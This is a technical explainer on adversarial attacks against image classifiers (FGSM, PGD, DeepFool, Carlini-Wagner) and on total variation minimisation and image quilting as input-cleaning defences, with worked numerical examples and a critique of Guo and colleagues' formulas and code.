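# Total variation minimisation and image quilting as defences against adversarial images

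## The attacks, the attacker's knowledge and the measures of success

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a well-chosen change to a picture can make them return the wrong label even when the change is too small for people to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such pictures adversarial examples. Work on the problem continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which examines how widespread the weakness is in convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition.

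Total variation minimisation and image quilting are two ways of cleaning a picture before the classifier receives it. The first replaces the picture with a smoother one that stays close to it. The second rebuilds the picture from small patches cut from other, clean pictures. Both methods are older than the problem of adversarial examples. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) turned them into defences in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then designed attacks that took the cleaning step into account. The two groups assume different attackers and measure perturbations in units that are easy to confuse.

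### The perturbation and the transformation

A picture $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$. The classifier returns the label $h(x)$. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ such that $x' = x + \delta$ gets a wrong label, where "small" means that some distance between $x$ and $x'$ stays below a stated limit.

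"Wrong" has two meanings. Guo and colleagues require $h(x') \neq h(x)$, so the label has to change. Athalye and colleagues require $h(x')$ to differ from the true label. If the classifier already mislabels an image, that image is adversarial without any perturbation under the second definition, but not under the first. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve.

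An input transformation is a function $g$ applied to an image $x$ before the classifier $h$, so that the system returns $h(g(x))$. A good $g$ removes the perturbation $\delta$ but keeps whatever $h$ needs to recognise the picture. These requirements conflict, since a $g$ that outputs plain grey removes every perturbation but also removes the picture. Guo and colleagues also want $g$ to be hard to differentiate, and preferably random, so that an attacker cannot easily compute an attack through it.

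### Five attacks

All five attacks rely on gradients. Training a network requires a loss $\ell(x, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight, and training uses this gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss. Backpropagation can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and an attacker uses that gradient to alter the picture and raise the loss, without changing the weights.

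**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\right).$$

Every pixel value moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit, $w^\top x$, to explain why this is enough to fool a classifier. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving each of the $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For the 224-by-224 picture and $\epsilon = 0.03$, that is about $4{,}500\,m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its typical effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and here it is roughly 12 times the root-mean-square weight. So a filter that works well against random noise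 may work badly against a perturbation of equal size whose signs an attacker has chosen.

**Iterative FGSM.** Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$. After each step they clip every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. They use a step size of one brightness level out of 255, and when $\epsilon$ is 8 levels their rule gives 10 steps. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack follow the curvature of the loss, which a single step ignores.

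**PGD.** Projected gradient descent is the general form of the same idea. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ returns the nearest point that respects it. If $S$ limits each pixel value separately, the projection is just the clipping in iterative FGSM. If $S$ limits the total length of $\delta$, the projection shrinks $\delta$ until it fits. Mądry and colleagues also restart the attack from many random points inside the allowed set, since one run can end at a poor local maximum. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does. The conjecture presupposes a gradient worth following, and a non-differentiable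 $g$ takes that away (at least until the attacker finds a substitute for it).

**DeepFool.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the shortest way across the boundary between two labels. For a linear two-class classifier that returns the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, geometry gives the answer at once: go perpendicular to the boundary, by

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

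With $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 5$, this is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, a step of length 1. A network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it by a linear function at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. When there are many labels, it steps towards the nearest linearised boundary. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation, though they believe it comes close.

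**The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.** Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the search as one minimisation that weighs the size of the change against its success. Their own version is targeted; Guo and colleagues use the untargeted variant,

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\left(-\kappa,\; Z(x')_{h(x)} - \max_{k \neq h(x)} Z(x')_k\right).$$

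Here $Z(x')_k$ is the network's raw score for label $k$, before conversion into a probability. The second term is positive while the original label has the highest score, and it reaches its minimum of $-\kappa$ once another label leads by $\kappa$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $\lambda$ that still produces a wrong label, because a large value puts too much weight on changing the label and too little on keeping the distance small.

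The margin $\kappa$ matters a good deal for defences that alter the picture. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack can stop as soon as the label flips, and if the example lies just across the boundary, a defence can presumably restore the original label easily. A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger perturbation and makes the network more confident in the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner recommend such high-confidence examples for testing whether an attack on one network also works on another.

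### How large a perturbation is

Two distances are most often used to measure the size of an adversarial change. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. An L-infinity limit of 0.03 lets the attacker change all 150,528 values, each by no more than 0.03. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An L2 limit restricts the overall change but lets the attacker choose how to spread it across the pixel values. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both measures, while changing every value by 0.03 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 11.6. Neither distance closely matches human perception, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

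FGSM, its iterative form and the usual PGD work with L-infinity. DeepFool in its standard form and the Carlini-Wagner attack above work with L2. To put all of its attacks on one axis, the study by Guo and colleagues uses the normalised L2 dissimilarity, which divides the length of the perturbation by the length of the picture and averages over $N$ pictures:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|x_i - x_i'\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}.$$

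Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used the same ratio to score the classifier, computing it from the smallest perturbations that DeepFool finds. Guo and colleagues use it to set the strength of the attack.

This ratio can be converted to and from brightness levels. If every pixel value changes by 0.03, or about 8 of 255 levels, the perturbation has length $0.03\sqrt{n}$. A picture with root-mean-square value $r$ has length $r\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio is $0.03/r$. For $r = 0.4$, the ratio is 0.075.

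Guo and colleagues show a picture with this pairing, an iterative FGSM attack with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and a normalised dissimilarity of 0.075. The match holds if 0.03 is the total change to each value, and the caption makes better sense on that reading. Taken literally, however, their formula uses $\epsilon$ as the size of each step and does not clip the total change, so ten steps could move a value by as much as 0.3.

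| Normalised L2 dissimilarity | Root-mean-square change, if $r = 0.4$ | In levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| 0.06 | 0.024 | 6.1 |
| 0.075 | 0.030 | 7.7 |
| 0.08 | 0.032 | 8.2 |

The same change gives a higher figure in a darker picture. At $r = 0.2$, a uniform change of 0.03 gives 0.15, twice the figure for $r = 0.4$. For attacks that spread their changes unevenly, the middle column is only an average, so single pixels can change by much more.

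Two statements in the literature need this conversion. Guo and colleagues say their attacks change pixel values by 8% on average. This looks like a normalised dissimilarity of 0.08, which would be 8% of the picture's own magnitude and closer to 3% of the full brightness range. Athalye and colleagues equate a normalised dissimilarity of 0.01 with a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.05 in their text, but their summary table gives 0.005. A perturbation of 0.05 would require a picture with a root-mean-square value of 5, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. The table's figure requires a value of 0.5, which is ordinary, so it is almost certainly correct.

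### Who knows what

Attackers can only follow gradients they can compute, so their knowledge determines which attacks are possible. Researchers sort the cases into black-box, gray-box and white-box, but Athalye and colleagues point out that different authors use these terms for different things.

| Setting | Has the network and its weights | Knows the transformation $g$ | Knows the random draws in $g$ | Gradient to follow |
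|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, in Guo and colleagues | no | no | no | that of some other network |
| Gray-box, in Guo and colleagues | yes | no | no | that of $h$ alone |
| White-box, in Athalye and colleagues | yes | yes | only their distribution | that of $h(g(x))$, or an approximation |

Black-box attacks are possible because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples computed on one network often fool another that has a different number of layers or was trained on different data. Attackers can therefore train their own network, attack it, and send the resulting images to the target.

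In Guo and colleagues' gray-box setting, the attacker knows the whole network, including every weight, although the term suggests only partial knowledge of it. The only thing the attacker does not know is that the input is transformed before it reaches the network. The attacker therefore differentiates $h(x)$, while the system in use computes $h(g(x))$. In one passage Guo and colleagues call the outcome of a gray-box test "white-box", and a reader who took that literally would wrongly conclude that the defences had passed a white-box test, which the paper does not include.

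Guo and colleagues fault earlier defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Yet their own gray-box test keeps part of the design secret. Many real attackers do lack this knowledge, and a defence that stops only them still has some use. But a transformation is hardly secret once it has been published. The random draws are easier to keep secret because the system can make new ones for every picture, much as a cipher can use a fresh key. Athalye and colleagues accept this distinction by assuming a white-box attacker who knows how $g$ draws its random numbers but not which numbers will come up.

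### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked pictures that the system classifies correctly. For a defended system, the transformation $g$ must be on during this measurement, because it may destroy detail that $h$ needs. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures still classified correctly under a particular attack and perturbation limit, and the figure is meaningless unless both are stated. It is only an upper bound on the share of pictures that are safe from every attack within that limit, because a better attack can lower the figure.

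Some papers report other ratios. Guo and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the share of predictions that it changes. Kurakin and colleagues define a transformation's "destruction rate" as the share of attacked pictures that it restores to the right label, counting only pictures that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when attacked.

Suppose a classifier gets 75 of 100 clean pictures right, and an attack makes it get 70 of those 75 wrong. A transformation that corrects 28 of the 70 has a destruction rate of 40%. The robust accuracy is 33% if the classifier still gets the other 5 right after the transformation and gets none of the 25 it originally misclassified right by chance. The destruction rate does not measure how many clean pictures the classifier gets wrong because of the transformation.

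### Cleaning the input before and in Guo and colleagues' study

Kurakin and colleagues needed their ratio because they were printing adversarial pictures and photographing them. To see how a camera affects a perturbation, they also tested simpler alterations one at a time, including blur, noise and JPEG compression. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested compression as a defence. Almost every image dataset consists of JPG files, so classifiers already handle compressed pictures, and compressing an attacked picture again might remove the attacker's small changes. In their experiments, this often helped against small FGSM perturbations but was not enough against larger ones, which gave a reason to try stronger transformations.

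Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of its input. Bit-depth reduction deliberately reduces that precision by rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues take the method from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). With 3 bits there are 8 levels, about 0.14 apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, rounding removes an upward change of 0.03 from about four fifths of them. The remaining fifth are close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it and change by the full 0.14, so the average change across all pixels is still about 0.03.

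Guo and colleagues compared five transformations, the first three as simple baselines:

1. cropping and rescaling, which averages the classifier's predictions over random crops of the picture, each enlarged to full size;
2. bit-depth reduction, to 3 bits;
3. JPEG compression, at quality level 75 out of 100;
4. total variation minimisation, which they also call "total variance minimization", applied after randomly dropping some of the pixels;
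5. image quilting, with patches from a database of clean pictures.

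## Removing fine-scale noise by total variation minimisation

Most photographs consist of areas where neighbouring pixels have similar values, separated by edges where the values change sharply. Noise from a camera sensor adds small differences between neighbours everywhere. In 1992 Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi published a way to remove such noise without blurring the edges. Guo and colleagues combine this method with random dropout of pixel values.

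### The Rudin-Osher-Fatemi model

The model treats the noisy picture $x$ as a clean picture plus noise, with an independent Gaussian draw for every pixel. Its estimate of the clean picture is the $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (z_i - x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The sum on the left is the data term, which grows as $z$ moves away from $x$. It uses squares because the log-probability of Gaussian noise falls with the square of its size. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ is the total variation of $z$, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixel values. For a single row of pixels,

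$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_i |z_{i+1} - z_i|.$$

In a picture, each pixel has a neighbour to the right and another below. The anisotropic version of total variation adds the absolute values of both differences. The isotropic version combines them as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(z_{i+1,j} - z_{i,j})^2 + (z_{i,j+1} - z_{i,j})^2}.$$

The anisotropic version penalises a diagonal edge more than a horizontal edge of the same length, and the isotropic version largely corrects this. The weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty on variation. At $\lambda = 0$ the best $z$ is the input itself, and at a very large $\lambda$ it is a uniform picture with the input's average brightness.

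Because the formula uses absolute differences, a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 to the total variation whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.06. If the formula squared the differences, the jump would add 0.36 and the ten steps only 0.036 together, so the minimiser would turn every edge into a ramp. Noise increases the total variation because it goes up and down again, and every reversal adds to the sum.

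An adversarial perturbation violates the model's assumption about noise because an attacker chooses the sign of each change. Whether total variation minimisation removes the perturbation therefore depends on how the attacker arranges those signs across the image.

### A row of eight pixels

A single row of eight pixels shows both outcomes when $\lambda = 0.04$. The row has four dark pixels with a value of 0.20, followed by four bright pixels with a value of 0.80. The perturbation added to them alternates between +0.03 and −0.03.

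| | Left four values | Right four values | Height of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating perturbation, before | 0.23, 0.17, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.83, 0.77 | 0.60 between the averages |
| Alternating perturbation, after | 0.21 throughout | 0.79 throughout | 0.58 |
| Constant shift on the left, before | 0.23 throughout | 0.83, 0.77, 0.83, 0.77 | 0.57 between the averages |
| Constant shift on the left, after | 0.24 throughout | 0.79 throughout | 0.55 |

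In the first case the alternation vanishes. The total variation falls from 1.02 to 0.58 and the data term rises from 0 to 0.004, so the objective drops from 0.0408 to 0.0272.

The areas settle at 0.21 and 0.79 instead of 0.20 and 0.80. Raising all four left-hand values by a small amount $t$ lowers the height of the edge by $t$ and reduces the total variation penalty by $\lambda t$, while the four squared deviations add $4t^2/2$ to the data term. The total is smallest at $t = \lambda/4 = 0.01$. The right-hand values fall by the same amount, so the edge loses 0.02 of its height. At $\lambda = 1.2$ the two areas would meet at 0.50 and the edge would disappear.

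In the second case every value on the left is 0.23, as if the attacker had brightened the dark area evenly. The output there is 0.24. The unperturbed value of 0.20 would have become 0.21, so the full shift of 0.03 remains. The shift adds no variation inside the area and reduces the variation at the edge.

The running total of the corrections $z_i - x_i$, added from left to right along the row, explains the difference and also proves that these outputs are the true minima. At the minimum, this total stays between $-\lambda$ and $+\lambda$. It equals $+\lambda$ wherever the output rises, $-\lambda$ wherever it falls, and 0 at the end of the row. In the first case the total runs through −0.02, 0.02, 0, 0.04, 0, 0.02, −0.02 and 0, which satisfies every condition. Corrections to an alternating perturbation cancel in pairs, so the total stays small. To undo a constant shift of 0.03, every correction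 would need to have the same sign, and after four pixels the total would reach −0.12, three times the limit.

### Random dropout

Guo and colleagues fit $z$ to a random subset of the pixel values. For every position and colour channel, they draw a random number $X$ that is 1 or 0, keeping the pixel value if $X = 1$ and dropping it otherwise. They then look for a picture with low total variation that agrees with the values they kept. In all their experiments, the dropout probability is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.03.

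The idea comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has values. This works when the signal is simple in some known way, and here the assumption is that most neighbouring pixels differ little. At a dropout of 0.5, half of the picture's values are kept, although the paper calls them a small set. A dropped value away from the border has four neighbours in its own channel, and the chance that all four are also missing is only 1 in 16. The method drops values independently in the red, green and blue channels, so a pixel typically loses some of its colours and keeps others. Since the total variation treats each channel separately, a surviving green value does not help restore the missing red one.

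In the row of eight pixels, dropout halves the number of values that constrain each area. Suppose the first two values on each side survive: 0.23 and 0.17 on the left, 0.83 and 0.77 on the right. Their averages are still 0.20 and 0.80, but each area now moves by $\lambda/2$, to 0.22 and 0.78, so the edge shrinks by 0.04, twice as much as before. If dropout instead keeps only the raised values, 0.23 twice and 0.83 twice, the output is 0.25 and 0.81.

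The output changes from one draw to the next, as Guo and colleagues intended. This variation is large when an area's average covers two values but almost disappears when it covers several thousand, so dropout mostly randomises fine detail. If the attacker has raised a whole area by 0.03, every possible selection of values from it is raised by the same amount.

Dropout also makes the position of an edge uncertain. If dropout keeps only the first two and last two of the eight values, the edge can lie anywhere among the four missing ones. In one dimension, a jump at any of those places has the same total variation as a gradual ramp, so the minimum is not unique. In an image, the kept pixels in the rows above and below usually narrow down the edge's position, because a ragged edge is longer than a straight one and so has a higher total variation.

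The paper says the reconstruction should be free of adversarial perturbations because they "tend to be small and localized". FGSM perturbations fit this description poorly, because FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount. The dropout keeps about half of the changed values, and the solver uses them to fill in the rest. Any further removal of the perturbation has to come from the smoothing.

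### The split Bregman solver

The objective is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it is still awkward to minimise. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, which is where most neighbour differences should end up. Each pixel also appears in the differences with its neighbours, so no pixel can be solved on its own. Guo and colleagues use the split Bregman method, which Goldstein and Osher developed for objectives built from absolute values in *The Split Bregman Method for L1 Regularized Problems* (2009). Goldstein and Osher applied it to both the Rudin-Osher-Fatemi model and compressed sensing. *Split Bregman* (2014), a web page about the method, lists it among the fastest solvers for total variation denoising and describes it as a reinterpretation of the older alternating direction method of multipliers.

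The trick is to give the differences a variable of their own. Write $\nabla z$ for the list of all neighbour differences in $z$, and introduce a second list $d$ that should equal $\nabla z$. Dividing the objective by $\lambda$ and writing $\mu = 1/\lambda$ gives

$$\min_{z,\,d}\; \sum |d| + \frac{\mu}{2}\|z - x\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|d - \nabla z - b\|^2.$$

The last term penalises the difference between $d$ and $\nabla z$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The list $b$ starts at zero and records the difference left over from earlier rounds. Each round has three steps.

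1. Hold $d$ and $b$ fixed and update the picture $z$. Everything that involves $z$ is now a square, so the minimum is the solution of a system of linear equations. The solver approximates it with Gauss-Seidel passes, which visit the pixels one at a time and set each to its best value given its current neighbours.
2. Hold $z$ and $b$ fixed and update $d$. Each difference is now independent of the others and has an exact solution called shrinkage: take $t = \nabla z + b$, move it towards zero by $1/\gamma$, and set it to zero if it is already closer than that.
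3. Add the remaining disagreement to the record: $b$ becomes $b + \nabla z - d$.

In the code that Guo and colleagues released, $\lambda = 0.03$ gives $\mu \approx 33.3$, and $\gamma$ is twice $\mu$. In the very first pass, with $d$ and $b$ still at zero, a kept value with four neighbours becomes

$$z = \frac{8 \times (\text{average of the neighbours}) + (\text{observed value})}{9}.$$

A dropped value has no data term and becomes the average of its neighbours. Both rules blur heavily, and the list $d$ restores the edges. With $\gamma \approx 66.7$, ideal shrinkage moves differences towards zero by 0.015. If an edge in $z$ still has a height of 0.60, shrinkage records it in $d$ as 0.585, and $b$ stores the missing 0.015. In the next round, the update of $z$ allows for the recorded jump before averaging neighbours, so it pulls the two sides together less strongly. If the height is still 0.60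 then, $t$ is 0.615 and shrinkage returns the full 0.60.

A difference of 0.01 instead becomes zero in $d$, and $b$ records the 0.01. The next update of $z$ then pushes these neighbours closer together. If the difference persists because the data term supports it, $b$ keeps growing until $t$ exceeds the threshold and the difference enters $d$. Because $b$ corrects for the approximation, the method can reach the exact minimum without a very large $\gamma$.

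By default, the released code makes 10 Gauss-Seidel passes per round and stops after 100 rounds, or once the root-mean-square change between rounds is at most 0.01. That threshold is about 2.6 of 255 brightness levels, a third of a 0.03 perturbation, so the output can differ appreciably from the exact minimum. The loose tolerance presumably saves time, since every picture needs its own run of the solver. Computing the derivative of the output with respect to the input would require differentiating through all of these rounds, or finding a substitute for that derivative.

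### The printed formula and the released code

The formula in Guo and colleagues' paper does not match their description of it. They write the minimisation as

$$\min_{z}\; \|(1 - X) \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{TV}} \cdot \mathrm{TV}_p(z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The factor $1 - X$ is 1 where $X = 0$, so the formula fits $z$ to the values that the method has dropped. The surrounding text has $z$ match the selected values, those with $X = 1$. The code agrees with the text: it builds a mask that is 1 for kept values and applies the data term only there. The factor should therefore be $X$. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, print the formula with the same factor $1 - X$, although their text too asks for a picture consistent with the randomly picked pixels.

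At a dropout of 0.5, the slip has no effect on the results, because $X$ and $1 - X$ have the same distribution. It matters at other settings. With a dropout of 0.9, for example, the text describes reconstructing the image from a tenth of the values, but a programmer who followed the formula would use nine tenths.

The formula and the code's default settings differ in other ways too.

| | Printed formula | Released code, default settings |
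|---|---|---|
| Values in the data term | those with $X = 0$ | those the method keeps |
| Form of the data term | Euclidean length | half the squared length |
| Total variation | lengths of whole row and column differences | differences at each pixel, isotropic option |
| Role of 0.03 | multiplies the total variation | becomes 33.3 and multiplies the data term |

The missing square changes the effect of $\lambda$. An image that minimises the unsquared length plus $\lambda$ times the total variation also minimises the standard objective with $\lambda$ multiplied by the length of the remaining difference between $z$ and $x$. A 224 by 224 colour image keeps about 75,000 values. If these differ from the output by a root-mean-square of 0.03, the length is about 8.2, so a nominal $\lambda$ of 0.03 acts like 0.25 in the standard objective. The smoothing would be about eight times as strong as in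 the code, and it would increase with image size.

The printed formula for total variation is also unusual. It takes the $p$-norm of the whole vector of differences between each row and the one above it, and does the same for columns. With $p = 1$ this is the anisotropic version, but Guo and colleagues set $p = 2$, which gives the Euclidean length of each row difference. If all 224 values in a row differ from the row above by 0.06, the pixel-by-pixel versions give 13.4, while the printed formula gives 0.90. The printed formula therefore penalises changes spread along a whole row much less, relative to isolated changes. The released code also includes this formula, but only for a solver that the default settings do not use. The paper names a different solver, split Bregman, so the experiments probably used the pixel-by-pixel version.

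The code uses two weights with opposite effects. The user-facing setting, `tvm_weight`, is 0.03 and, like $\lambda$, gives more smoothing as it increases. The code passes the inverse of this setting to a split Bregman routine, which Guo and colleagues adapted from scikit-image, an open-source image library, to accept a mask. The routine's own weight multiplies the data term, so a larger value gives less smoothing. Calling the routine directly with a weight of 0.03 would therefore give $\lambda \approx 33$, about 1,100 times the intended value, and flatten almost everything in the picture.

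The code drops values by setting them to 0, then identifies the dropped values by checking which ones changed, so a value that was already 0 always counts as kept. When the solver fills in a dropped value, it divides the sum of the neighbours by four even on the outer border, where a value has only two or three neighbours. This pulls dropped border values towards black, though they make up less than 1% of a 224-by-224 picture.

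The package also offers a variant that looks better suited to L-infinity attacks. It allows each kept value to move by at most 0.03 from its observed level and lowers the total variation as far as that permits. On the row with the alternating perturbation, without dropout, it would give 0.20 and 0.80, with no loss of contrast. But changing the data term does not solve the problem of smooth shifts. The dark area that the attacker has brightened to 0.23 would move further up, to 0.26, because that reduces the difference in brightness across the edge.

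### Lost texture, reduced contrast and staircases

The objective does not distinguish a perturbation from real detail with the same pattern. If the alternating 0.23 and 0.17 come from woven cloth, the method removes the weave. With $\lambda = 0.03$ and the isotropic formula, even without dropout, it entirely removes a checkerboard of single pixels whose values are 0.085 above and below their average. That deviation is about 22 of 255 brightness levels, nearly three times a perturbation of 0.03. Fur, grass and gravel have variation at this scale, and a classifier that relies on it to tell similar animals apart would have less information to use.

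Larger details lose contrast. In the row of pixels, an area next to one edge moved by $\lambda$ divided by the number of its pixels. In a picture, a uniform patch moves towards its surroundings by about

$$\lambda \times \frac{\text{length of the boundary}}{\text{number of kept values}},$$

where the length counts pixel sides. A square patch $k$ pixels wide has a boundary of $4k$ and, at a dropout of 0.5, about $k^2/2$ kept values per channel. At $\lambda = 0.03$ it loses $0.24/k$ of its contrast. A patch 4 pixels wide loses 0.06, a quarter of the difference between 0.50 and 0.74, and one 100 pixels wide loses only 0.0024. The eye of a distant animal can fade in this way while the animal's outline stays clear.

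Total variation minimisation can turn gradual changes in brightness into staircases. With $\lambda$ set to 0.04 again and no dropout, the rising row 0.20, 0.23, 0.26, 0.29, 0.32, 0.35 becomes 0.235, 0.235, 0.26, 0.29, 0.315, 0.315. The ends flatten and the middle keeps its slope. Adding an alternating perturbation of 0.03 changes the input to 0.23, 0.20, 0.29, 0.26, 0.35, 0.32, and the output is then 0.235, 0.235, 0.275, 0.275, 0.315, 0.315, which has three flat steps. The perturbation made the row fall at every second pixel, and minimisation merges each falling pair into one level. This removes the perturbation, but the output still differs from that of the clean row. In a photograph, the same process can turn a shaded cheek or an evening sky into flat patches with false edges between them.

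Guo and colleagues demonstrate the method on one photograph. After processing, the differences between the original and the attacked picture nearly vanish in the background. Guo and colleagues report that the method also changes the picture's structure in non-uniform regions, but they expect this to do little harm because no attacker designed those changes. That is reasonable if the attacker does not know about the transformation. However, the staircase shows that the changes depend on the perturbation, so an attacker who knows the transformation could in principle try to steer them.

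### Perturbations near edges and at low frequency

Alternating perturbations disappear in flat areas because each reversal adds variation, but an alternating perturbation on a slope may not cause any reversals. For example, raising the second value of the row 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 by 0.03 and lowering the third by 0.03 gives 0.20, 0.43, 0.57, 0.80. The row still rises throughout, so its total variation is still 0.60. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the output is 0.24, 0.43, 0.57, 0.76, compared with 0.24, 0.40, 0.60, 0.76 without the perturbation. Minimisation moves the end values inwards but leaves the perturbation in the middle unchanged.

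Focus, motion and resizing usually spread the edges in a photograph over several pixels, forming a slope. An attacker can adjust the value of each pixel on this slope without increasing the total variation across the edge. The method still penalises variation along the edge, so the smoothing removes part of a perturbation that changes in that direction. Dropout also replaces about half of the altered values with estimates from their neighbours. Still, the method removes the least of the perturbation where it preserves the picture's own structure, and a classifier probably needs those places to recognise shapes.

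Away from edges, how much of the perturbation is removed depends on the width of the region over which it keeps the same sign. The formula for the loss of contrast applies here too, because the solver handles a patch that an attacker has brightened by 0.03 like any other patch with a contrast of 0.03.

| Width of a square patch with a shift of 0.03 | Amount removed, at $\lambda = 0.03$ and dropout 0.5 | Amount left |
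|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels or less | 0.030 | 0 |
| 16 pixels | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 32 pixels | 0.0075 | 0.0225 |
| 64 pixels | 0.004 | 0.026 |

These figures are approximate because they assume that the patch stays flat and that the random draw keeps exactly half of its values. The dividing line is a width of roughly 8 to 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. An attack that uses only low frequencies, meaning patterns that change slowly across the picture, can stay above that line. A larger $\lambda$ would raise the line but erase more of the picture. Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.06 removes the shift from patches up to 16 pixels wide, but it also removes the same 0.03 of contrast from every real object of that size.

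## Rebuilding the image from clean patches by quilting

Total variation minimisation starts from the attacked image's pixel values, so any part of the perturbation that it does not smooth away remains. Image quilting builds a new image entirely from small patches of clean photographs, using the attacked image only to choose them. The classifier receives this new image.

### Efros and Freeman's texture synthesis

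Quilting comes from computer graphics. Efros and Freeman (2001) introduced it in *Image Quilting for Texture Synthesis and Transfer* to turn a small sample of a texture, such as a photograph of rice grains, into an unlimited amount of the same texture. One of Efros's earlier methods built the new texture pixel by pixel and searched the whole sample for each one. Much of that searching was unnecessary, because in most complex textures the pixels already in place leave almost no choice for the next. Efros and Freeman therefore copied whole square blocks.

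Their program fills the new picture row by row. Each new block overlaps the blocks above it and to its left by a sixth of its width. The program searches the sample for blocks that match the existing ones in the overlap, and picks one at random from those whose error is within 10% of the lowest. It then cuts the overlapping blocks along a ragged line and pastes in the new one.

The line should run where the two blocks look most alike. For a vertical overlap, let $e_{i,j}$ be the squared difference between the blocks at row $i$ and column $j$. Working down the rows, the program computes the cost of the cheapest path from the top to each pixel:

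$$E_{i,j} = e_{i,j} + \min\left(E_{i-1,j-1},\; E_{i-1,j},\; E_{i-1,j+1}\right).$$

The smallest value in the last row marks the end of the best cut, and the program traces the path back from there. Suppose the overlap is three pixels wide and three high:

| Row | Squared differences $e$ | Cheapest path so far $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
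| 3 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.03 |

The best cut passes through the middle pixel of the top row and the right-hand pixels of the other two rows, with a total error of 0.03. The best straight cut, down the right-hand column, has a total error of 0.11.

The same paper describes texture transfer, which is closer to the later defence. In texture transfer the blocks must also resemble a target picture, so the program minimises $\alpha$ times the overlap error plus $1 - \alpha$ times the squared difference from the target. Efros and Freeman used this to render a man's face in rice, using bright patches of rice for the bright parts of the face. They sometimes made three to five passes, shrinking the blocks by a third each time and raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

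### The adaptation to attacked pictures

Guo and colleagues in effect make the attacked picture the target and set $\alpha$ to zero, so each patch only has to resemble the part of the picture it replaces.

| | Texture synthesis | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the patches | one sample of a texture | 1,000,000 patches from ImageNet training pictures |
| Patch size | chosen by the user for each texture | 5 by 5 pixels |
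| Basis for choosing a patch | agreement with neighbouring patches | similarity to the attacked patch |
| Random choice among | all blocks within the error tolerance | the $K$ nearest patches |
| Joining method | cheapest path through the overlap | minimum graph cut |

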